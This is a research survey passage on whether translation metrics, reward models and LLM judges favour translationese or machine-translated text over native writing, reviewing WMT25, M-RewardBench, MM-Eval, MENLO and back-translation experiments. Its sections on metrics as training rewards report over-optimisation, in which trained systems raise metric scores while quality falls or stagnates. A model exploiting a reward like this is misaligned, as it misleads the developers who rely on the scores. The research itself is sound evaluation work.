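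Human translation is not always better, either. Depending on the novel, readers chose the machine version for between 4 and 88 percent of passages. When readers chose between whole excerpts of about 8,000 words, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators placed the human reference in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. A metric is therefore sometimes right to score a machine translation above a human one, and only human ratings of the same texts can show when it is wrong.

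### Agreement with human raters

For the 2025 contest at WMT, Lavie and colleagues measured how often each metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as human raters, with partial credit that depended on how certain each ranking was. They did this once with all the translation systems and once with only those that developers were unlikely to have tuned using metrics, mostly general language models and public translation services.

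| Metric | What it receives | All systems | Untuned systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and reference | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source and translation | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.495 |

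The two Sentinel metrics are deliberately denied part of the input. Sentinel-src never receives the translation, so it cannot distinguish a good one from a bad one, and its 0.509 is what a useless metric would score. COMETKiwi did only slightly better. Sentinel-cand never receives the source, so it cannot check accuracy as COMETKiwi can, but it agreed with human raters better than COMETKiwi in both columns. The test texts were unusually long and difficult, which may have hurt COMETKiwi, but the result suggests that a metric can achieve much of its agreement with people from the translated text alone.

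LLM judges did best at ranking translation systems but poorly at ranking individual translations of the same source. Simple metrics that compare a translation with a reference, such as one that counts shared character sequences, did best at the second task. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this result, which reverses the pattern of recent years.

The contest also showed that most metrics have great difficulty recognising text in the wrong dialect or variety when it is otherwise fluent. Some systems were asked for Egyptian Arabic but produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Human raters gave many of the Arabic translations less than 10 points out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified these failures, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flagged translations that are real failures. A second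 human rater scored 98 percent and the best metrics 84 percent. Sentinel-src reached 76 percent without receiving the translations, and most metrics scored barely higher.

### Quality estimation as a training reward

A metric that needs no reference can score any output, so developers can use it as the reward when they train a translation system. He et al. (2024) tried this in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* and ran into over-optimisation, in which the reward kept rising while the translations got worse. The metric gave high scores to some plainly incorrect outputs, and training made such outputs more common. He et al. then used simple rules to detect these outputs and subtracted a penalty from their reward, after which training improved the translations.

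By 2025, tuning against metrics was common enough to distort the contest at WMT. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that might have been tuned, COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. We would expect this if developers had optimised their systems for metrics like COMET and the scores had risen faster than the quality. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

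Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but that human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. It was still the strongest of the small, open models, placing in that category's top group for 10 language pairs. The inflated scores made a good system look like the best one, which is milder damage than in the 2024 experiments, where quality fell outright.

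In the table above, Sentinel-cand gained more than any other metric when the tuned systems were removed, rising from 0.572 to 0.684. Few developers would tune a system against Sentinel-cand, because it ignores the source. A plausible explanation is that tuned systems learn to produce wording that metrics of this type score highly, whatever the source text is. The same approach would also work against a reward model, which usually has no source text to check.

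### General reward models as judges of translation

Reward models receive a source text when the prompt asks for a translation. Gureja and colleagues included such prompts in M-RewardBench, alongside the translated chat, safety and reasoning questions that make up most of the benchmark. They started from a dataset in which human translators had rated five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. They made easy pairs from the translations with the highest and lowest ratings. For the hard pairs, they used two of the remaining three, with ratings close together but at least half a point apart. They made 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for each direction between English and German and between English and Chinese.

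The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 50. GPT-4o, which had the highest average, is an LLM judge, and the other two are reward models.

| | Average | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 87 to 98 | 61 to 80 |
| Eurus RM 7B | 80.0 | 85 to 96 | 59 to 82 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 89 to 94 | 60 to 74 |

These models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. Two small reward models, neither a specialised translation metric, came within three points of GPT-4o. All three easily identified the better translation when the other was bad, but struggled when both were decent. On hard English-to-German pairs, none scored above 61 percent. The pairs differ in overall quality, not specifically in literalness, so the benchmark cannot show whether the errors favour literal translations.

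A model that judges other answers well does not always judge translations well. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges to score translated book excerpts and compared the resulting rankings with human ones. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. GPT-4o scored 0.39. If there are no ties, that means it ordered about 70 percent of pairs correctly, close to its average of 72 percent on the hard pairs of M-RewardBench. Prometheus 2 7B, a judge trained on English feedback, scored only 0.13.

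Pombal and colleagues then added 80,000 synthetic examples of rated translations to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter judge. Its tau on the book excerpts rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Its accuracy on other judging tasks changed only a little. It rose from 64.6 to 67.5 percent on MM-Eval, a benchmark written mostly by native speakers, and did not improve on the general part of M-RewardBench (78.2 against 78.0 percent).

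### From translation metrics to reward models

Reward models might have the same biases as reference-free translation metrics because both are language models trained to imitate human judgement. But a metric receives the original text and is trained to score accuracy, while a reward model receives a prompt and is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

This difference matters most for literal translation. "Ese nombre no toca una campana" matches its English source word for word, and a metric can score that match as accuracy. A reward model scoring a Spanish answer to a Spanish question has no English sentence to compare it with, so it should treat the same wording as merely odd. The exceptions are prompts that contain the source, such as a request to translate a letter or to summarise an English article in Spanish. Scoring the sentences without the English source would show how much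 of the bias depends on it, but Marmonier and colleagues did not do this.

The bias could also arise without a source text. An evaluator that has never learned an idiom cannot give credit for it and may treat it as an error. This could lower the scores of native writing in any language the evaluator knows poorly, as seems to be the case for Qwen3 8B with Greek. The link between translation evaluation and chatbot evaluation is especially direct for LLM judges, because the same model grades translations in one study and chatbot answers in another.

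The higher scores that metrics give machine translations of novels over published ones apply less easily to reward models. A published translation can lose points for departing from the original, but a reward model scoring an answer about cooking oil has no original to compare it with. If it scores a back-translated answer above the native one, the reason must be the answer's wording or its fit with the question.

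The differences between languages in metric scores may not appear in reward model scores at all. Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics tend to give lower scores to translations into languages with little training text, partly because those translations are usually worse. Reward models can err in the opposite direction, as in the earlier Ukrainian example. Metrics learn from absolute ratings, so their scores are less prone to the offset that Bradley–Terry training allows in reward models.

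Over-optimisation is the problem that carries over best to reward models, since it requires only an imperfect score and a system trained to raise it. If a reward model scores translated wording even slightly higher, training could amplify that preference. Testing whether reward models and judges have this preference requires experiments without a foreign source text, such as those in which Zhang and colleagues give a judge a human answer and its back-translation.

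## What can the multilingual reward benchmarks detect?

Since 2024, researchers have built several benchmarks that test evaluators outside English, mostly by measuring pairwise accuracy. Such a benchmark can show that an evaluator favours translated text only if some of its pairs compare a translated answer with a native one, but in nearly every case both answers in a pair come from the same source.

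### Translating an English benchmark

Gureja and colleagues made M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench, an English benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts and both answers into 23 languages. They removed items that translated badly or make sense only in English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon". Each language has 2,869 pairs, half of which test mathematics or code. With few exceptions, the correct choice is the answer that was better in English.

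Zhou and colleagues, who use the same data, say that professional human translators produced the translations, which contradicts the benchmark's own paper. This matters because the non-English texts carry traces of a single machine translation system.

Translation can also make a label wrong, for example if the better answer loses what made it better when translated into Hindi. Gureja and colleagues therefore asked native speakers to choose between the two answers in a sample of pairs. The native speakers agreed with the original label 84.1 percent of the time in Hindi, 86.7 percent in Indonesian and 80.0 percent in Spanish. After the researchers refined the data, agreement rose to 94.2, 95.3 and 98.0 percent. Most disagreements arose when an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Part of the rise came from the researchers discussing the disagreements with the annotators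 and updating the labels to match what the safety questions test. The check is good evidence that the better answer usually stayed better in translation, but it doesn't test style, because native speakers could still pick the better of two equally stilted answers.

LLM judges were on average 3 points less accurate in the other languages than in English. Reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO models each lost more than 8 points on average. The largest loss was 6 points for a judge and more than 13 for each of the other two types. Much of the loss came from chat questions, on which the reward model URM Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6.

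The language changes along with the origin of the text, so these losses don't measure bias against translated text alone. Translation probably accounts for part of the loss, since accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with a weaker system. But the benchmark has no untranslated Hindi to compare with.

Later benchmarks have repeated the design. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses translations by Gemini 3 Pro to test judges of answers about images in 25 languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) converts 419 pairs into Chinese and into a Chinese-English mixture, and checks whether judges make the same choices. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian language model, reports scores on a Russian version of RewardBench 2.

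### Answers produced in each language

*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) argues against translating whole benchmarks because mistranslations and awkward phrasing can affect an evaluator's judgement. Its benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, divided into five main subsets that cover 6 to 11 languages each.

Only the chat and linguistics subsets of MM-Eval, 18 percent of the pairs, consist of material that people wrote or compiled, so the benchmark as a whole was not written by native speakers. The chat subset uses answers that people wrote and ranked, and the linguistics subset covers rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike. For the reasoning subset, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics question in the question's language, and the researchers paired a right solution with a wrong one. In the "language hallucination" subset, the rejected answer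 is a copy of the chosen one with foreign words inserted.

The safety subset is the only one whose chosen and rejected answers have different origins. The rejected answers are unsafe English texts that Google Translate put into each language, while the chosen answers are refusals that GPT-4o mini wrote directly in that language. Eight of the twelve evaluators scored below 50 percent, the level of random guessing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.8 percent.

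The subset cannot show whether evaluators prefer the translated answers because they are translated, since the translated answer always complies with the request and the other always refuses. An evaluator that favours compliance would make the same mistakes as one that favours translated text. A comparison with English helps a little, because the English unsafe answers need no translation. Accuracy was 18.4 percent lower in low-resource languages than in English, even though Son and colleagues found the translated answers less fluent than the refusals. If evaluators mainly penalised awkward text, these pairs should have been easier than the English ones. A preference for translated text would explain the drop, but so would a poor grasp of the language.

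Recent judges do much better on both benchmarks. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge, DIBJudge, to ignore traces of translation. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent from their comparison of DIBJudge with other judges.

| | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 85.8 | 71.9 |
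| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 88.1 | 77.5 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | 89.7 | 88.8 | 76.3 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 90.1 | 88.6 | 85.3 |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 91.4 | 87.5 |

For these judges, the gap between English and translated pairs has shrunk to less than two points. Reward models have also improved. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats the baselines from the original M-RewardBench study.

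High accuracy on translated pairs, such as those in M-RewardBench, may be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in practice. Son and colleagues had five reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in many languages. The models' ranking on MM-Eval closely matched their success at this task (R² = 0.85), but their ranking on M-RewardBench did not. However, five models is a very small sample, and style should matter least in mathematics.

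### Ratings by native speakers

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) directly study whether an answer sounds native, which the other two benchmarks barely test. They wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers translated them and filled in local details. One template is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country. Language models then wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three native speakers from the region rated each answer from 1 to 5.

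The resulting 6,423 pairs cover 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English, Spanish and Portuguese. Each prompt tests fluency, tone, local tone or local facts. The annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that native speakers can rate these qualities consistently when given detailed instructions.

Whitehouse and colleagues had judges grade the answers on the same scale, either one at a time or side by side. They inferred each preference from the two grades instead of asking for it, and counted it as correct if it matched the human result, which could be a win, a loss or a tie. Random guessing would therefore score about 33 percent. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

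| | One answer at a time | Both answers together | Both together, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.5 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| o3 | 45.1 | 58.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7 | 59.2 | not tested |

Judges that saw one answer at a time did only a little better than guessing. One likely reason is that a judge gives two decent answers the same grade when it sees them separately, which counts as a tie. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a study of Indian languages in which direct scoring also did worse than pairwise choice. Agreement between judges and people (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance) averaged 0.31 for direct scores and 0.49 for pairwise choices.

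The fine-tuned models were trained with reinforcement learning on the human ratings, which made Llama 4 Scout more accurate than any model that wasn't fine-tuned. Accuracy still varied widely by language. The fine-tuned Qwen3 4B reached 82.1 percent in Turkish but only 37.9 percent in Bangladeshi Bengali. Whitehouse and colleagues also used this judge as a reward to train a policy model.

MENLO has no translated answers and no answers written by people, so researchers cannot use it to compare the two directly. It could support an indirect test, because answers written by language models contain varying amounts of translationese. A researcher could measure the translationese in each answer and check whether judges grade the answers with the most translationese higher than native speakers do.

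*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has people judge every pair of answers on five criteria, including naturalness. The separate ratings distinguish an answer that sounds better from one that is more truthful or relevant. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Language models wrote all the answers, and the 20 prompts shared by all the languages are human translations from English.

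Judges did poorly on naturalness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve, had a macro-F1 of 40.2 out of 100. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the three outcomes (first answer, second answer and tie). The five best judges agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.47) much more than with people (0.24). If judges share a bias toward certain wording, using a panel of them will not remove that bias.

The human labels for naturalness are also uncertain. Annotators declared a tie in 95.1 percent of French pairs but only 2.5 percent of Hindi pairs, a gap that is hard to explain by the answers alone. A single annotator labelled each pair before a review, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure how much annotators agree.

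Some benchmarks cover a single language or focus on culture. Mikhailov and colleagues list REPA, which has 1,003 Russian pairs that people judged on eleven criteria. Anugraha and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge scored 74.1 percent on IndoPref, an Indonesian benchmark, and 89.2 percent on M-RewardBench. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions and labels, so this gap does not show that translated pairs are easier. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests reward models on the knowledge, values, safety norms and language of ten cultures. *JuICE* (2026) has people mark the exact words that contain a cultural or linguistic error, which could show whether a judge misses phrases that native readers would object to.

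The table compares the main designs.

| | Languages | Source of the answers | Correct choice | Origin of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench | 23 | Google Translate, from English | Better answer in English | Same |
| MM-Eval, main subsets except safety | 6 to 11 each | People or language models, in each language | Correct, preferred or unmixed answer | Same |
| MM-Eval, safety | 10 | Generated refusals, translated unsafe answers | Refusal | Different, but tied to the label |
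| MM-Eval, language consistency | 122 | Human translators | Coherent reading test | Same |
| MENLO | 47 varieties | Language models | Answer that native speakers rated higher | Same |
| PRIMEAPE | 7 | Language models | Answer that an annotator preferred | Same |

### How accuracy hides a bonus for translated text

Suppose an evaluator gives a good native answer 1.2 and a bad native answer 0.4, and adds 1.5 to anything translated.

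| | Native | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Bad answer | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The good answer scores 0.8 higher than the bad one when both are native or both are translated. The evaluator ranks both pairs correctly, so the results don't reveal the bonus for translated text. But if the good answer is native and the bad one is translated, the bad one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.2.

In general, write the score as s = q + bt. Here q is the score the answer would get without any effect of origin, b is the bonus, and t is 1 for translated text and 0 for native text. For two answers A and B,

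s_A − s_B = (q_A − q_B) + b(t_A − t_B).

When one translator produced both answers, t_A equals t_B, so any bonus (b above zero) or penalty (b below zero) for translated text cancels out. When only the worse answer is translated, the evaluator wrongly ranks it higher if b is larger than the difference in quality. The per-prompt offset from Bradley–Terry training could not cause this mistake.

Real evaluators do not give every translated answer the same bonus. A long answer may contain more traces of translation than a short one and earn a larger bonus, which would reverse the evaluator's choice in some pairs and change its accuracy. But the accuracy figure would not show whether a wrong choice was caused by an uneven bonus or by something else.

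MM-Eval's language-consistency subset might seem to avoid the problem, because it compares scores across 122 languages. Each prompt requests a reading-comprehension test in a given language. The chosen answer is a real test that people translated, and the rejected answer combines a passage, a question and answer options from different tests. Son and colleagues then calculate

LCI = (1/N) Σ ΔS_i / max ΔS,

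where ΔS_i is the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected answers in language i, and N is the number of languages. An evaluator with the same gap in every language gets 1. Commercial judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while open models struggled to exceed 0.6. The gap tended to narrow in low-resource languages, where good answers got lower scores and bad answers got higher ones.

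The index measures how well an evaluator separates good answers from bad ones in each language, but it is also built from score differences. In the four-number example, good and bad answers differ by 0.8 in both native and translated text. If one language had only native answers and another only translated ones, the index would be a perfect 1 despite the bonus of 1.5.

Experiments with DIBJudge show that a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which of two judges is less biased. Zhang and colleagues measured bias as the share of verdicts that favoured the back-translation over the human text, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when they reversed the order of the two texts. Adding two training tasks cut this share from 42.1 to 14.7 percent, while accuracy rose only from 87.1 to 89.2 percent. Bias usually fell as accuracy rose, but in a separate comparison, a version with a bias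 of 15.0 percent was slightly more accurate than one with a bias of 5.3 percent (86.6 against 85.9 percent).

Even the translation questions in M-RewardBench have this weakness. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested the translation metric COMETKiwi on the hard pairs. It scored 86 percent on English-to-Chinese translations, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o, but did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. In the idiom tests by Marmonier and colleagues, the same metric scored literal Chinese translations slightly higher than idiomatic ones. An evaluator can therefore do well on these pairs and still favour literal wording.

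### A pair that would reveal the effect

The benchmarks lack pairs in which one answer is native, the other is translated, and native readers rate them as equally good. Because q_A equals q_B in such a pair, the scores differ only by the bonus. An unbiased evaluator should choose the translated answer about half the time. With 400 independent pairs, it would choose the translated answer in about 45 to 55 percent of them in 19 out of 20 tests, so 60 percent would be strong evidence of a preference. Each judge should see every pair in both orders, because many judges favour the first answer.

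Someone would have to write the native answers from scratch, and readers would have to rate both versions without knowing which was translated. They should rate correctness and naturalness separately. Matching the answers on naturalness would exclude the translations that sound most foreign, so the result would apply only to good translations. A second set, matched only on correctness, could include clumsy translations, but the evaluator's choices on that set would have to be compared with those of native readers.

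*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) has pairs of this second kind, each with a Swedish sentence containing translationese and a more idiomatic alternative. It tests which one a language model favours, with and without the English source. It doesn't test reward models, but the same pairs would work for them, and their scores for each sentence would show the size of the preference as well as its direction.

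## Do judges prefer machine-translated text to native text in the same language?

The evidence so far suggests that judges mostly do not prefer machine-translated text. In the most direct experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave LLM judges a human-written and a machine-translated version of an answer in the same language. The judges chose the human version more often in every language for which the paper lists detailed results. They chose the machine version much more often in languages with little training text than in other languages, but this could simply be because they read those languages poorly.

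### The back-translation experiment

The human texts come from three multilingual datasets: Aya (questions with answers), XL-Sum (news articles with summaries) and Belebele (passages with multiple-choice questions). Zhang and colleagues made the machine version of each text by back-translating it with NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters. The 5 percent limit on differences in length means that a judge's bias toward long answers can have little effect. NLLB is a specialised translator, not a chatbot, so a judge cannot favour the machine version for resembling the judge's own writing.

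The languages fall into three resource levels of ten languages each, except that XL-Sum has only eight at the medium level. The judges evaluated 200 pairs per language on Belebele.

In the "parallel" setting described earlier, the two versions differ only in wording. In the "perturbed" setting, the machine version also contains a planted error, such as a wrong answer marked as correct in a reading test. A judge that picks the machine version in this setting has made a mistake, regardless of style.

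Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which a judge changed its mind and calculated

S = M / (M + H),

where M is the number of pairs in which the judge chose the machine version both times, and H is the number in which it chose the human version both times.

Suppose a judge sees each of 200 pairs twice. It picks the human version both times in 120 pairs, the machine version both times in 40, and a different version each time in the other 40. Then S = 40/160 = 0.25, so the judge preferred the human version in three quarters of the pairs where its choice was consistent. S would be 0.5 for a judge with no preference and higher for one that favours machine translation.

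Zhang and colleagues call S "bias severity" and treat lower values as better. That makes sense in the perturbed setting, where the machine version is wrong and the ideal value is 0, but less sense in the parallel setting. A judge with an S of 0.03 picks the human version 97 percent of the time. If native readers find the two versions equally good, that judge is strongly biased toward the human version.

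### Where does the machine version win?

The detailed results cover 27 to 29 languages per dataset and four judges, namely a general Qwen3 model and three versions of it fine-tuned for judging. No average for any language exceeds 0.5. The table gives S for the general model.

| | High-resource average | Medium-resource average | Low-resource average | Highest single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
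| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 | Yoruba, 0.472 |
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 | Pashto, 0.168 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 | Amharic, 0.303 |

The judge comes closest to preferring machine-translated text in Yoruba, where it chooses at about chance. On Aya, ordinary fine-tuning raises the score for Zulu from 0.338 to 0.464 but lowers the score for Amharic from 0.376 to 0.201.

Zhang and colleagues define translationese bias as judges "systematically favoring machine-translated text", and these figures do not fit that definition. The 42.1 percent mentioned earlier, for a judge trained without the two extra tasks, is also below half. All these figures come from the perturbed setting, so they show that judges make more mistakes in low-resource languages.

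A judge can make such mistakes without liking translated text at all. Suppose it notices the planted error in only 60 of 200 pairs and picks the human version both times. On the other 140 pairs it guesses, separately for each order. By chance, it will pick the machine version both times in about 35 pairs, the human version both times in another 35, and contradict itself in 70. Then

S = 35 / (60 + 35 + 35) ≈ 0.27,

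which is the low-resource average for Aya. A judge that understood nothing would score 0.5, about the same as the general model in Yoruba.

The number of dropped pairs would help distinguish guessing from preference. This guesser contradicts itself on 70 of 200 pairs, whereas a judge that really prefers machine wording would rarely do so. But the tables list only S, so a reader cannot tell which kind of judge produced a value of 0.27.

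The results for Amharic, which appears in all three datasets, also suggest that S depends heavily on the task. The general model scored 0.376 on Aya, 0.303 on XL-Sum and 0.122 on Belebele. A fixed preference for machine-translated Amharic should not produce a threefold difference, which could easily arise if errors are harder to spot in some tasks than in others.

The best evidence for a real preference comes from GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues tested on Belebele before they built their own judge. The share of its verdicts favouring machine translation also rose as resource level fell, and was minimal for high-resource languages. Machine translation is usually worse in low-resource languages, so a competent judge should reject it more often there. But a judge that can't detect the flaws in a bad translation will pick it closer to half the time, so only a share well above 0.5 would rule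 out that explanation.

### What is in the pairs?

The Belebele passages were written in English and translated by people into the other languages. For Hindi or Zulu, the experiment therefore compares a human translation with a machine back-translation of it. This measures the effect of an extra layer of machine translation and provides little evidence about how judges treat native Zulu text. The English passages are native text, and for those the general model chose the machine version only 7 percent of the time. Aya and XL-Sum are better suited to the question because they are not translations of a single English set, although some of their human texts may be translations too.

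The machine versions are also odd. In the Chinese example about oil, the machine version replaces nearly every word with a near-synonym but keeps the clause order. 提供能量 ("provides energy") becomes 供应热能 ("supplies heat energy"), 应 ("should") becomes the more literary 宜, and 避免 ("avoid") becomes 防止 ("prevent"). The Belebele example replaces the ordinary word for time in "a waste of time" with 光阴, a word suited to proverbs or poems. A system translating that phrase from English would be unlikely to produce it.

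The printed examples look more like thesaurus substitutions than back-translation, which tends to return common words. They also share few word sequences with the originals, whereas NLLB's back-translations elsewhere in the paper score 52.4 out of 100 on BLEU and so must share many. If the whole test set resembles these examples, it tests how judges react to stilted synonyms, and a judge is right to pick the human version.

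The meaning also shifts slightly. In the summary of a Brazilian meat scandal, "some countries and organisations" becomes "many countries and institutions", and in the answer about oil, "an important source" of fat becomes "the main source". Both pairs are examples of the parallel setting, in which the two versions should mean the same thing.

Among the printed examples of the perturbed setting, only the Belebele one combines back-translation with an error. The "machine" versions in the Aya and XL-Sum examples are the human text with an error added. The Aya version repeats the human answer with only its last clause changed, so that it recommends limiting oil "to promote fat intake". The XL-Sum version now says that countries relaxed their restrictions on Brazilian meat. If these examples are typical, the Aya and XL-Sum figures measure how well judges spot errors rather than how they respond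 to translationese.

A stronger design would vary the writer and the translator separately. Valentini and colleagues did this for their classifier of translated text. Alongside native and human-translated passages, they used Google Translate to translate two sets of English passages, one written by people and the other by language models. Because both sets went through the same translator, a classifier that reacts to translationese should treat them alike, while one that reacts to the style of language models should not. They also had Gemini and Llama translate the human-written passages, to check for patterns specific to one translation system.

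The same texts could be used to test judges. A judge that scored both machine-translated sets above native German would be favouring translated wording, while one that scored only the set written by language models higher would be favouring machine prose. Native readers would also have to rate the texts, which they did not do in the experiment with NLLB.

### Can judges recognise unnatural wording?

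A judge can favour or penalise translated wording only if it detects the difference, and in small languages it often seems not to. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares scores from LLM judges with those from native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, but 0.16 for the quality of the Bashkir itself, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

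The judges' average scores for different models also covered a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers. On language quality, the judges ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers ranked them the other way round. These results would be expected if the judges often guessed and rarely gave very high or very low scores.

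In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), native annotators read generated Estonian customer dialogues. They found 84 percent of them coherent and rated their fluency 2.1 out of 3 on average. They said that the tone was too formal and that some expressions felt translated from English, and they compared the writing to that of an upper-intermediate learner. LLM judges' scores matched theirs imperfectly, but the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so even a perfect judge could not have matched all of them.

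*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* includes a study with similarly poor agreement between judges and people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. These languages each have at least tens of millions of speakers, so the problem also occurs in languages much larger than Bashkir.

Newer judges can do much better when they have something to check the text against. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated translations into five languages with the source text in view. Its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.80 on average, and at least 0.73 even in Khmer and Javanese. Adding a human reference translation made little difference. But when the judge sees the source, much of this agreement can come from catching mistranslations, which takes less feel for the language than noticing that a correct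 sentence sounds foreign.

Judges lean towards native wording when asked explicitly about naturalness. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 12 European languages and had Gemma 3 27B rewrite them to remove traces of translation. They trained one model on answers to the translated prompts and a second on answers to the rewritten ones. On creative-writing tasks, an LLM judge told to assess naturalness preferred the second model's answers 63.8 percent of the time.

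Both models wrote directly in the target language, so the judge never compared a translation with an original. The change in training also altered more than style. Rewriting changed about a quarter of each prompt but nearly two thirds of each answer, measured by edit distance, while the average predictability of the answers barely changed. The 63.8 percent figure therefore suggests that the judge preferred the results of more natural prompts, but it does not establish whether the judge was reacting to translationese.

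In the same study, Gemma 3 27B also scored the prompts for quality, one at a time. The translated prompts averaged 3.21 and the rewritten ones 3.26. This comparison is closer to the question because the two sets had similar content in the same language, and the judge scored the less translated set slightly higher. Gemma had done the rewriting itself, which could have biased its scores toward the rewritten prompts, yet the gap was still only 0.05. This judge seems close to indifferent between the two when it isn't asked about naturalness.

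Language models do favour translated wording when preference is measured by the probability they assign to a text. For *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, a native Swedish speaker chose 600 film and television subtitles that a translation system had rendered awkwardly, and wrote a better version of each. In "Simone, your gift", the system translated "gift" as *gåva*, which is too formal for the scene, and a Swede would say *present* instead. Some errors are much worse, such as translating "this dope watch" as a watch for drugs.

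The dataset included these translations because they were bad, so a model that can recognise natural Swedish should nearly always give the native speaker's version a higher probability. The small models in the study often did the opposite. They did worse when the prompt included the English sentence, which biases them towards a literal translation, but they often made the same mistake without it.

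A model may assign *gåva* a high probability and still mark it down when asked whether it sounds natural. The models tested were also much weaker than those usually used as judges. But the result does show that a language model can prefer translated wording, and this preference might affect its judgments when the prompt doesn't mention style.

### Reward models and back-translated answers

All of these experiments concern LLM judges or plain language models. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of scalar reward models in *reWordBench*. They studied robustness, meaning whether a model still picks the better answer after harmless changes to the text. They translated English items from RewardBench into Spanish and back five times, and kept a result only if its meaning was similar enough to the original on an automatic measure. The test covers chat and safety questions but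 not mathematics or code.

The table compares text that was back-translated, text that a language model paraphrased, and text in which a program deleted a letter from 30 percent of the words. The figures are pairwise accuracy in percent.

| | Original | Back-translated | Paraphrased | Missing letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 90 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 75 | 75 | 88 |
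| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| QRM Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| InternLM2 20B | 88 | 74 | 80 | 82 |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 2 27B | 83 | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Skywork-Critic Llama 3.1 70B (LLM judge) | 92 | 79 | 82 | 90 |

These models lost between 5 and 15 points with back-translation, in every case more than they lost with missing letters. Paraphrasing within English caused a similar loss, so most of the drop probably comes from rewording in general rather than from translation itself. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models overfit to the wording of their data. That would fit these results, because a missing letter leaves the familiar phrasing in place.

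Part of the loss may also come from real changes in the answers. Translating an answer into Spanish and back five times can erase the detail that made it better, and the similarity check is too coarse to catch every such case. If the two answers are equally good after translation, no model can reliably pick the one that was originally better.

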